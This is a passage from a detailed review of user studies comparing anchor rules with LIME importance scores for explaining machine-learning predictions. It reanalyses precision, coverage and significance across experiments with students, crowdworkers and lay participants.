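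The students may not have relied on the rules alone. In the simulations, a single anchor covered 1% to 7% of the recidivism cases on average, depending on the model, whereas the students answered 25% after seeing one. They may have added their own hunches, or the researchers may have shown them unusually broad rules. Broad rules do exist. In the 2016 workshop paper, the two best-chosen anchors for the Adult data together covered 65% of cases, close to the 62% that students answered after seeing two anchors. The 2018 paper does not state how the researchers chose which cases to explain.

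Students spent less time per prediction with anchors than with LIME in all six comparisons. Some of the difference may come from skipped cases, since a person can skip a case as soon as one condition fails. The paper does not give separate times for answered and skipped cases.

In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but had done better with anchors. Many students said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially when they had more than one explanation to keep in mind.

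### Counting the cases nobody answered

Human precision covers only the cases that students chose to predict. Multiplying it by perceived coverage gives the share of all cases that students predicted correctly. On the Adult dataset after one explanation, that share is 43% with anchors (1.00 × 0.431) and 61% with LIME (0.683 × 0.892).

This measure is harsh on anchors, because it treats "I don't know" as an error. A person who had to answer would sometimes guess right. The researchers trained their models for tables on balanced data, so a coin toss should match the output about half the time. With anchors, 57% of the Adult cases went unanswered, and half of those is another 28 points, for a total of 72%. LIME gains only 5 points and reaches 66%. The same calculation for the other tasks, with a one-in-five chance of guessing the answer to a picture question, gives these figures:

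| Task and number of explanations | Correct out of all cases: anchors | Correct out of all cases: LIME | With guesses added: anchors | With guesses added: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one | 43% | 61% | 72% | 66% |
| Recidivism, one | 24% | 54% | 62% | 77% |
| Adult, two | 54% | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| Recidivism, two | 43% | 46% | 71% | 64% |
| First picture, one | 30% | 41% | 43% | 47% |
| Second picture, one | 27% | 41% | 42% | 51% |

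LIME leads in all six rows if skipped cases count as wrong, and in four if they count as guesses. On the recidivism data after one explanation, it leads by a wide margin either way. If LIME users had guessed right on half of the cases they skipped, students with an anchor would have had to guess right on about 70% of theirs to do as well.

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying average precision by average coverage. Suppose one student answers all ten cases and gets six right, while another answers two and gets both right. Their average precision is 80% and their average coverage is 60%, which multiply to 48%, but together they got 8 of 20 cases right, or 40%. The 50% guessing rate is also an assumption, and it may be too low. Before seeing any explanation, students answered 64% of the recidivism cases and were right on 83% of those, so they presumably had decent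 hunches about many cases they later skipped. If the rate is too low, the figures underestimate the anchor group's accuracy most, because that group skipped the most cases.

With no explanation, students correctly predicted the model's output in about 53% of all recidivism cases, or 71% with guesses added for the cases they skipped. After they saw two anchors, the figures were 43% and 71%. In these results, anchors made the students more selective without clearly helping them predict the model across all cases.

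Ribeiro and colleagues would object that this is the wrong thing to count. They call high human precision "paramount for real interpretability", because people who are confident about a model but often wrong can hardly claim to understand it. The students were also following instructions when they skipped cases. Recognizing what one doesn't know is useful in practice, too. A loan officer who tells an applicant "I can't say what the system will decide" does less damage than one who promises a loan that the system then refuses.

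Suppose a correct prediction earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Per 100 cases, anchors then score higher on Adult after one explanation (43 points to 33), on recidivism after two (42 to 29) and on the first picture (27 to 11), while LIME scores higher in the other three comparisons. A heavier penalty for wrong predictions strengthens the case for rules. If a wrong prediction loses two points, anchors also lead on the second picture, though LIME still leads on recidivism after one explanation and on Adult after two.

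On the other hand, a measure that ignores skipped cases may reward very narrow rules. A rule that applies to three people can have perfect precision even if users learn almost nothing about the model from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required an answer to every question so that their results would not favour "overly niche explanations".

### Why students, and what others made of the result

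All 26 participants had taken a machine-learning course or were taking one. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited them so that the experiment could rely on them knowing terms such as "model", "prediction" and "cross validation". This was sensible for a small experiment, because forward simulation requires participants to set aside what they believe about a person's income and predict what a model will output, and someone who has trained a classifier will readily accept that the two can differ. Hase and Bansal similarly required a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas.

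If participants need a machine-learning background to follow the task or the explanations, people without it might do worse, or might do worse with one kind of explanation than with the other. Lay people might find weighted sums even harder than the students did, which would widen the advantage of rules. But they might also not realize that a rule doesn't cover cases outside its conditions, and assume that an applicant who doesn't meet the conditions for refusal will get the loan. They would then lack the caution that the anchors result depends on. An experiment with 26 machine-learning students can't show which of these would happen.

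The abstract of the *Anchors* paper refers only to "users", and later writers have often left out that they were machine-learning students. In a textbook chapter on anchors, Goerke and Lang say that rules have the advantage over LIME of being easy to interpret "even for laypersons", but they cite no test on laypersons. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents another rule-based method, describes the rules from anchors and two similar methods as easy to interpret even for people who are not data scientists. Yu and colleagues write that the if-then form is "directly readable by humans". These claims may be true of reading a rule, but the experiment tested whether students could use rules to predict what a model would do, which is a different skill.

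Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that rule-based explanations had been "proven" to give higher precision than feature-based ones. They chose anchors for their own experiment because of the precision people reportedly achieved with them in 2018, and tested them on 300 lay people from Mechanical Turk. Each participant judged 50 real cases, using either census records to decide whether a person had a high income or criminal records to decide whether a defendant reoffended. Some had no help, some saw the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an anchor.

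Adding the anchor made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on either dataset. Only 4 of the 100 people who saw anchors were more accurate than the model, compared with 10 of the 100 who saw predictions alone. These participants had to work out the truth about a person, while the 2018 students had to work out the model's output, so the two results are compatible. But this result shows that high human precision in forward simulation is a poor reason to expect better decisions.

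Other researchers have been more cautious. *Rules or Weights?* credits anchors with better precision and less effort in "some forward simulation tasks" and finds no universal winner in the wider literature. Later tests on people with little or no machine-learning training support that caution. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed six kinds of explanation to 438 crowdworkers, most of them non-experts. Comprehension was highest with LIME (mean score 41.2) and lowest with anchors (23.0). Many of the questions were about which features mattered most and which way they pushed the prediction, which a list of scores shows directly but a rule does not.

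## The 2020 test that required an answer to every question

In the 2018 experiment, the comparison between rules and importance scores depended on how you counted the cases that students skipped. Hase and Bansal tested both kinds of explanation again in 2020, along with three others, and did not allow skipping. On tabular data, LIME clearly helped people predict the model's output, while the evidence for anchors was inconclusive. But the experiment was too small to show that LIME was better than anchors.

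### Four controls

Hase and Bansal used four controls, each of which prevents a particular error.

The 2020 test used different cases for explanation and testing, so that the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. A LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, and anyone who sees it for a test case can read off the model's likely output. The paper lists three earlier studies that used the same cases for both purposes.

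They also compared accuracy with a baseline in which people saw the same examples and predictions without explanations, because people can learn about a model from the examples alone.

As a third control, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Their model for film reviews was right 81% of the time, so on randomly chosen reviews, a person who could always tell praise from criticism would match 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. On the balanced set, the same person would match only 50%.

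Balancing doesn't remove every shortcut, because people may get the same cases wrong as the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem when they used language models in place of human participants. On several balanced datasets, the language models matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs when given only the task and the names of the categories. Always giving the true answer would have scored 50%, so the language models must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations raised their scores only slightly. A researcher who hadn't tested them without explanations could easily have credited the explanations with the whole score.

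Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question so that people using narrow rules could not raise their scores by skipping cases. If a rule covers 5 of 100 cases, a person who applies it correctly and guesses right on half of the other 95 scores only about 52%. But people get no credit on this test for knowing when not to predict, which the anchor users did well in 2018.

### Five explanations and two tests

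The test used excerpts from film reviews, which one neural network classified as positive or negative, and the Adult census records from the 2018 experiment, from which another network predicted income.

LIME explanations listed five features with their weights, and anchors used the same settings as in 2018. A prototype explanation showed the stored example most similar to the input, along with the features that made it similar. This required a special network that classifies each input by its closest stored example. The decision-boundary method changed the input one feature at a time until the prediction flipped, and showed the steps. A composite explanation combined all four.

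The forward simulation test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 cases with their true labels and the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the first 16. Next they reviewed the original 16 cases with explanations added, and finally they predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions measured how useful an explanation was.

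Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can predict how the model will respond when an input changes. Participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and had to predict the model's output for the edited version. They did this for up to 32 inputs, then repeated the same items with explanations of the original predictions. The edits changed the model's prediction half the time, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

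The participants were 32 undergraduates, tested in person. Hase and Bansal required them to have taken a computer science or statistics course because the explanations were quantitative. Some of these students may still count as non-experts in machine learning, but they were probably more comfortable with numbers than most people. The researchers also used a screening test to check that participants understood their explanation method, and dropped two who scored poorly. This makes sense for measuring what an explanation can do for someone who understands it, but it means the results can't show how often people misunderstand each kind of explanation.

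### Changes in accuracy

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs on film reviews and 71% on census records. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards, with both tests combined.

| Explanation | Film reviews: change (95% interval) | p | Census records: change (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (−8.6 to +10.6) | .834 | +11.25 (+2.4 to +20.1) | .014 |
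| Anchors | +1.71 (−7.7 to +11.1) | .704 | +5.01 (−3.6 to +13.6) | .234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 (−6.0 to +13.4) | .421 | +1.68 (−8.4 to +11.8) | .711 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (−15.2 to +11.3) | .756 | +5.27 (−4.8 to +15.4) | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 (−7.3 to +14.9) | .486 | +0.33 (−10.0 to +10.6) | .952 |

Only the interval for LIME on census records excludes zero. That result still calls for some caution because the table contains ten comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of .014 or lower about 13% of the time.

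Hase and Bansal also grouped the results by test instead of by dataset. The only clear gain in accuracy was with prototypes in counterfactual simulation, at 9.53 points (p = .032), but accuracy with prototypes fell by 2.64 points in forward simulation. With LIME, accuracy rose by 5.70 points in forward simulation and 5.25 in counterfactual simulation, while with anchors it rose by 0.86 and 5.66. None of these four gains was statistically significant.

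One example from the test shows why a rule may not help much when an input changes. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. LIME didn't help either, because it gave the changed words tiny weights that didn't suggest the prediction would flip. Across all methods, people who had seen explanations got this item right only 7 out of 13 times.

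### Did LIME beat anchors?

The p-values of .014 and .234 come from tests of whether each method improved accuracy, so they don't show whether LIME improved it more than anchors did. That comparison depends on the difference between the two gains, which is 11.25 − 5.01 = 6.24 points.

A rough test is possible from the published intervals. Half the width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points for LIME's gain and 4.4 for that of anchors. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is

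√(4.5² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.3 points.

LIME's lead is about one standard error (p ≈ .32). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +19 points, so the data are compatible with either a large advantage for LIME or a modest one for anchors. On film reviews, anchors led by 0.72 points, which is negligible given the uncertainty.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, gives a more extreme example of the same mistake. P-values of .2 and .005 correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, even though the first p-value looks like no evidence and the second looks like strong evidence.

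If LIME's true advantage on census records were 6 points, an experiment would need roughly eight times as much data per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Many responses from few people

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions, including second sessions by ten of the students. The sessions were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset. The researchers made sure that each combination had at least three full sessions and assigned the remaining participants to the composite method. Sessions averaged 56 responses, so the 179 responses for LIME on census records came from only three or four people.

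Responses from the same person are not independent. One student who is good at adding weights can raise the score for LIME on dozens of items. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling people as well as items when they calculated the intervals. That is the right approach, but three or four people are too few to show much about how people in general vary, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

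The design also doesn't quite isolate the effect of explanations, although Hase and Bansal say it does. As in the wolf experiment, no group went through both rounds without explanations, so some of the change in accuracy may have come from practice. The effect of practice was probably small, since accuracy barely changed in most conditions, and it shouldn't favour one method over another.

The forward test may have underestimated LIME and anchors. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned once they could no longer see the examples. Hase and Bansal also did not use submodular pick or a similar procedure to choose the examples, because such procedures don't work for prototypes or decision-boundary paths.

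### Ratings and confidence

Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system had made its prediction. LIME and the composite received the highest average ratings on both datasets, although the composite had no clear effect on accuracy. Prototypes had the lowest average rating on census records, even though they had improved counterfactual simulation.

In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal could compare each rating with the corresponding answer. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census records. They therefore found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, though they could not rule out a modest relationship.

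In a later experiment, the explanation that people rated highest made them worse at predicting the model's output. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) adapted the forward test for 36 students with a background in computer science, who had to predict whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or a machine. Each student saw explanations from LIME, anchors or SHAP, another method that computes importance scores.

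| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | .006 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | .551 |

Students rated LIME as the most useful of the three. Inaccurate scores may have misled them, because LIME did no better than random scores in one automated check of whether explanations pointed to the right parts of a text. SHAP explanations look much like LIME's and did not reduce accuracy, so the result is evidence against LIME on this task rather than against importance scores in general. The anchors were also weaker than usual because Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the required precision from 0.95 to 0.75 to keep computing times manageable.

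Explanations can also raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual simulation test with 28 volunteers, using explanations that the language model GPT-4 wrote for its own yes-or-no answers. With these explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

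### MaNtLE: rules in plain English

In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) compared LIME and anchors with explanations written in ordinary sentences. MaNtLE is a language model trained on about 200,000 artificial classification tasks. Given about ten cases with a classifier's predictions, it produces a sentence such as "95% of the time, income is above $50,000 if education is not 'dropout'". This is an if-then rule with a stated confidence, so the comparison with anchors is between two kinds of rule. An anchor starts from a single prediction, whereas MaNtLE's rule describes a pattern in a group of them.

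The researchers first tested the explanations on a simulated user, a program that turned each explanation into predictions. Each method could call the classifier only 15 times, which severely handicapped LIME by leaving it one altered copy per case instead of its usual 5,000. On the cases MaNtLE had used to write its explanations, the simulated user matched an average of 72% of the classifier's predictions with MaNtLE, 65% with anchors and 53% with LIME, across three datasets and four types of classifier. But on new cases, anchors did best with 60%, followed by MaNtLE with 55% and LIME with 51%.

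For the human study, Menon and colleagues recruited 23 workers on Mechanical Turk and let LIME and anchors use their full computing budget. The workers predicted a classifier's outputs on the Adult data before and after seeing explanations. Their predictions improved in 46% of instances with MaNtLE, 15% with LIME and 19% with anchors. They got worse in 19% of instances with MaNtLE, 38% with LIME and 31% with anchors.

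The average accuracies are less impressive:

| Explanation | Altered cases: before | Altered cases: after | New cases: before | New cases: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% | 56.9% |
| Anchors | 63.1% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| MaNtLE | 53.8% | 60.8% | 66.1% | 67.7% |

MaNtLE's largest gain came on altered cases, where its users had started far below the others. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt even without help. Even after the gain, these users were less accurate than those who saw LIME. On new cases, the gain was only 1.6 points. Menon and colleagues warn against comparing the raw accuracies because workers differed in how well they did before seeing explanations. With only 23 workers, such differences could also account for much of the change.

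In addition, every MaNtLE explanation the workers saw had a stated confidence of at least 85%. In a pilot study, people had marked explanations down simply for being less confident, and the researchers considered that unfair to MaNtLE. The result therefore applies to MaNtLE's more confident explanations.

In a separate survey, 25 people who had or were pursuing a university degree rated their overall preference for MaNtLE at 3.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.16 for LIME. They found anchors informative but disliked how few cases the anchors covered.

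LIME and anchors both lowered the crowdworkers' average accuracy on the Adult data, but both had raised the average accuracy of Hase and Bansal's undergraduates. This may be because the crowdworkers were not selected through a university course and a screening test, as the undergraduates were. But the studies also used different classifiers and numbers of features, and both were small enough that chance could have had a large effect on the results.

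## Rules and importance scores shown to lay people

Most direct comparisons of LIME and anchors so far have used students or a few dozen crowdworkers. The doctoral thesis *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) compared the two on 280 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and a paper on the study followed in 2025. People shown rules were best at identifying the features listed in their explanation, in at least one of the two tasks. But participants did not have to predict the model's output, so the result does not show that rules helped them do so.

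### Three explanations in two forms

Delaunay trained two neural networks. One predicted whether a person was underweight, healthy, overweight or obese from 15 features such as family history, diet and exercise, and was right 78% of the time. The other predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending on a four-level scale from 8 features, and was right 67% of the time.

Participants saw LIME scores, an anchor, a counterfactual explanation or only the model's prediction. Each explanation came as a chart or a bulleted list, so with the prediction-only group there were seven groups of 20 people for each model. Delaunay varied the form because software usually shows importance scores as bars, and rules and counterfactuals as sentences. Had he done the same, any advantage of rules might have come from the text format.

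The chart version of a rule gave each condition its own bar. In one example, the model predicted "obese" for a person with a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26, and no physical activity. Family history alone gave that prediction with 50% confidence, adding the age range raised it to 71%, and adding the lack of physical activity raised it to 90%. The text version also described how each condition raised the confidence. People in the rule groups therefore received a number for each condition, which an ordinary anchor doesn't have, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the if-then form from that of the numbers.

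Each participant judged four cases. For each one, they read about a person, made their own prediction and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the model's prediction, with an explanation unless they were in the control group. Next, they looked at a list of all the features and ticked the ones they thought the model had used. Finally, they could change their prediction, and they rated their confidence again and how well they understood the model. After the last case, they filled in questionnaires on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

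### From ticks to a comprehension score

Delaunay scored the ticks against the features in the explanation. Let T be the set of features a participant ticked and E the set in the explanation. Then

precision = |T ∩ E| / |T| and recall = |T ∩ E| / |E|.

Precision here is the share of a person's ticks that match the explanation, and recall is the share of the explanation's features that the person ticked. This precision differs from both the precision of a rule and the human precision in the 2018 anchors experiment.

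The thesis illustrates the scoring with "User J", who saw rules in the obesity task:

| Case | Ticked | In the explanation | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Same list as the explanation | Same list | All | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The thesis gives a precision of 1/3 for case 4, but it should be 1, because the only feature ticked was a match. User J's averages are 0.83 for precision and 0.63 for recall. As case 4 shows, a person who ticks only the most obvious feature gets perfect precision but poor recall.

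### Effects in one task and in both

In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with importance scores and about 0.3 with counterfactuals. The control group, who had no explanation to read, also scored about 0.3. Their score reflects how often ordinary guesses about obesity happened to match.

The type of explanation also affected precision in the recidivism task, where importance scores again had a median above 0.5. However, Delaunay singles out rules as the best type only for obesity. Most of the other effects appeared in the obesity task alone:

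| Measure | Obesity | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Type of explanation (p < .001) | Type of explanation (p < .001) |
| Recall | Type (p < .001), and type combined with form (p < .01) | No clear effect |
| Understanding, as rated after each explanation | Type (p < .05) | No clear effect |
| Change in confidence | Chart or text (p < .01) | No clear effect |
| Switching to the model's prediction | Type combined with form (p < .05) | No clear effect |
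| Final questionnaires | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Delaunay suggests that the difference between the tasks arose because the obesity model had nearly twice as many features to choose from, and because people are more likely to have preconceptions about the causes of obesity than about reoffending.

Chance could also explain some of these results. The thesis reports 108 significance tests, including those for age, education and gender, and nine gave p-values below .05. About five would do so if nothing had any effect. The results for precision are far too strong to be due to chance, but the ones marked p < .05 could be. Each test also compares all the groups at once, so even a strong result doesn't by itself show that rules beat importance scores.

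Showing people a chart instead of text mainly affected their confidence. When the obesity model disagreed with a participant's first prediction, charts raised the participant's confidence more than text did. Delaunay suspects this is because charts look as if more work went into them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports no evidence that the type of explanation affected objective comprehension, and concludes that format may sometimes matter more than content for people's experience.

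The better format for recall also depended on the type of explanation. People who saw scores or rules about obesity found more of the listed features when they read text, while people who saw counterfactuals did better with a chart. With rules, text also made people less willing to switch to the model's prediction, which isn't necessarily bad, since the model was wrong about one case in five.

How well people felt they understood the model did not correlate with their precision or recall. Answers to the final questionnaires did not distinguish people who had explanations from those who had none. When Delaunay asked the control group what was good and bad about the explanation, some answered without seeming to notice that they hadn't received one.

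In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 online participants four kinds of explanation and asked them to judge statements about each, some that followed from the explanation and some that went beyond it. Feature importance was among the easiest to understand and among the most often over-interpreted. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than people who recognised its limits.

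### What a precision of 0.9 means

A participant could get a perfect score by copying the features from the explanation, without knowing how the model combined them. Copying is easiest with a rule, because it lists only a few conditions.

A list of importance scores has no such natural end. LIME normally reports only the strongest features, but Delaunay set it to score all of them. The chart merged the weakest into a bar labelled "Other features". In the thesis's obesity example, five features had their own bars and the rest shared that one. A participant could reasonably conclude that the model had also used some of the features in the shared bar, and tick a few of them. Those ticks would lower precision if Delaunay did not count the features as important.

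People who also tick features outside the rule may understand the model better than those who don't, because an anchor can leave out features that the model uses. Suppose the model uses eight features and the rule contains three of them. Anna ticks those three and gets a precision of 1. Ben ticks the same three plus two others that the model uses, and gets 3/5. His score is lower because precision is measured against the rule, even though he has identified more of the features the model uses.

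According to Delaunay, people shown counterfactuals mostly identified the features in the explanation but added others from their own ideas about obesity, which nothing in the explanation excluded. Rules don't exclude other features either, but people apparently added fewer to them, perhaps because they took the rule for a complete account of the prediction.

People shown rules had higher precision than people shown importance scores, even though their shorter lists should have put them at a disadvantage. Someone who copies a three-feature rule and adds two wrong guesses has a precision of 3/5, or 0.60. Adding two wrong guesses to a copied list of five features gives 5/7, or 0.71. The lower precision of people who saw importance scores suggests that they strayed further from the explanation, perhaps because they found it harder to read, trusted it less or took the "Other features" bar seriously.

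The choice of task probably helped rules. In the slides for his thesis defence, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2023) attributed the poor results for counterfactuals partly to how he had measured understanding. He proposed that future studies test counterfactuals with what-if questions, importance scores by asking people to generalise to similar cases, and rules by asking them to identify important features. The experiment had used the last of these tasks, the one he matched to rules, for all three types. Giving each type its own task would be fairer in one sense, but it would leave no common measure for comparing them.

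Even for questions about features, rules don't always work best. Crowdworkers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues did best with LIME. However, they also had to judge how the features ranked and the direction of their effects, while Delaunay asked only which features the model had used.

Delaunay also replaced people who failed a simple check after reading the introduction, until every group had 20 people who had passed. Ten people could not answer a question about how body mass index is calculated, and 30 wrongly answered one about the purpose of the recidivism prediction. The check covered the instructions and not the explanations, so it shouldn't favour one type of explanation over another. But it excluded roughly one recruit in eight, and those people might have struggled most with any explanation.

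### Lay people predicting a model

Precision and recall don't measure whether people can predict a model's output for a new case. The main experiment in *Rules or Weights?* tested this on 340 Prolific participants. Two neural networks classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features each. Participants saw the weights of a linear model that approximated the network, a small decision tree that did the same, or a random mix of the two. They predicted 40 outputs, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Half of the outputs belonged to each category, so guessing would score 50%.

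People did better with rules than with weights when they could see the explanation. On the mushroom dataset, participants with the tree in view were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those with the weights in view. But when the rule groups had to remember the tree, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation in view, and on the wine dataset their accuracy from memory was 72.3%, higher than the rule group's.

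The interviews in the paper's preliminary study suggest why. To use a tree from memory, a person has to remember the attributes, their thresholds and the order in which to check them. One participant compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. With weights, a person often needs to remember only which features raise the prediction and which lower it. The kind of data also matters. The mushroom model depended less linearly on its features, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

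In a harder task, people had to change one feature to flip the model's output. On the wine data, those shown weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those shown rules 26.8%. On the mushroom data, the two groups did not differ significantly.

These explanations described the whole model, so the results don't apply directly to LIME and anchors. They are still relevant to Delaunay's finding, because his participants could see an explanation while they picked out features, and people in this study used rules best under that condition. The researchers also screened participants much more strictly, excluding another 300 people, nearly half of everyone they tested, for failing questions on the interface and the explanations.

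### Which explanations people prefer

Asking people which explanation they like is much easier. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 workers on Mechanical Turk and collected 4,970 choices. Each time, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and picked the explanation they preferred. The inputs were small photographs, tweets that the model had rated positive or negative, recordings of single spoken words, and heartbeat traces.

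The six methods were LIME, anchors, SHAP, saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ (a related kind of heat map) and explanation by example. Explanation by example showed the training examples most similar to the input, based on the network's internal activity. Jeyakumar and colleagues wrote their own software for this method because they found none ready to use.

The table gives the percentage of times people chose each method when it was one of the two options. A method with average appeal would score 50%. The researchers left out combinations they could not adapt well.

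| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Anchors | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |

For tweets, crowdworkers liked importance scores far more than rules, whereas the machine-learning students in the 2018 poll preferred rules. But the students had just used both kinds of explanation to make predictions, while the crowdworkers only compared two displays. LIME's display marked the words of a tweet as positive or negative and gave probabilities. In one of the paper's illustrations, the anchor is the single word "with", which looks like a poor reason for calling a tweet positive even if the model does behave that way.

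Jeyakumar and colleagues excluded tables of features, such as loan applications, from their experiment because such data is usually modeled with linear models or decision trees, which the researchers considered interpretable already. Their results therefore have little bearing on the census and recidivism tasks used in most comparisons of rules and scores.

Preferences show which explanations people find appealing, and that matters to anyone who wants customers or patients to read them. Jeyakumar and colleagues claim only this, and they warn against concluding that any method is inherently superior.

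More worryingly, people may dislike an explanation because it is accurate. The researchers describe a picture of an aeroplane in which a heat map highlights the sky. A person might prefer a map that highlights the plane. But if the model relies on the sky, the map they like less reveals a bad feature, as the highlighted snow did in the wolf experiment. Similar training examples don't disappoint people in this way because they don't show which parts of the image the model used.

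People may also be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Prolific participants to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pension. During ten practice cases, one group received useful explanations, another received explanations that only restated what they already knew, and a third received none. All three groups then did ten test cases without help. The group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with uninformative ones (p = .0025), yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. The group with useful explanations also earned higher accuracy bonuses than the group with none, but its average error was not significantly lower (p = .07).

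Preferences can also change with the task. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted rules more than examples when making decisions, but trusted examples more in a simplified proxy task.

The explanation a person prefers may not be the one that works best for them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants used feature-importance maps, decision trees and explanations in words. Those who liked the maps best did not perform best with them. Across the whole group, however, explanations in words were the most popular and led to better performance than the maps.

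## Rules as advice: diabetes, loans and an optimisation task

Identifying the right features does little to help a patient decide how much insulin to inject. Three research teams gave people recommendations with a rule attached and measured how they used them, in tasks about insulin doses, loan applications and an imaginary egg cooker. The rules helped people see which factor had determined a recommendation, but it is much less clear that they helped people decide.

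### Insulin advice for people without diabetes

In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. They ran two experiments, each with a different group of 45 Dutch adults. Because patients differ widely in what they know and believe about insulin, the researchers recruited people without diabetes and asked them to imagine being a patient. The criteria also ruled out people with a diabetic friend or close relative. Sixteen participants turned out to have such a friend or relative, and another knew the disease from work, but the researchers kept them because they answered questions about diabetes no better than the rest. The paper calls the participants laymen with respect to diabetes, and the recruitment criteria did not mention machine learning.

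Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and the temperature. Some factors called for a higher dose and others for a lower one, while mood, caffeine and water made no difference. One group of 15 saw only the advice, another also saw a rule, and a third also saw examples. In one of the paper's illustrations, the rule is that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. The matching examples are a 7-degree day when a lower dose proved right and a 31-degree day when a normal dose did. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand. Unlike an anchor, their rules also covered what the system would advise under other conditions.

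In the first experiment, participants worked through 18 situations with advice, and two of the three groups also saw explanations. All participants then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, and for each one they predicted the advice and picked the factor that would decide it. The rule group picked the right factor more often than either of the other groups (p < .001), while the example group did not clearly differ from the group given no explanations (p = .796). This is a harder test than Delaunay's feature-ticking measure, because these participants couldn't copy the answer from an explanation on the screen.

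However, the three groups did not clearly differ in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264). Knowing the decisive factor should have helped people predict the advice, because each factor always pushed the dose in the same direction. But the group without explanations had also seen 18 pieces of advice, and the situations were fairly intuitive. That group identified the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. A person could also correctly predict "lower dose" while crediting the wrong factor. And with 15 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, of roughly one standard deviation, so rules may have improved prediction somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

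People who saw rules felt more strongly that they understood the system than people who saw no explanations did (p = .001). Across all participants, that feeling was not detectably related to how well they predicted the advice (r = −.007) or named the factor (r = .192). Xuan, Small and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide to understanding.

### Following advice that may be wrong

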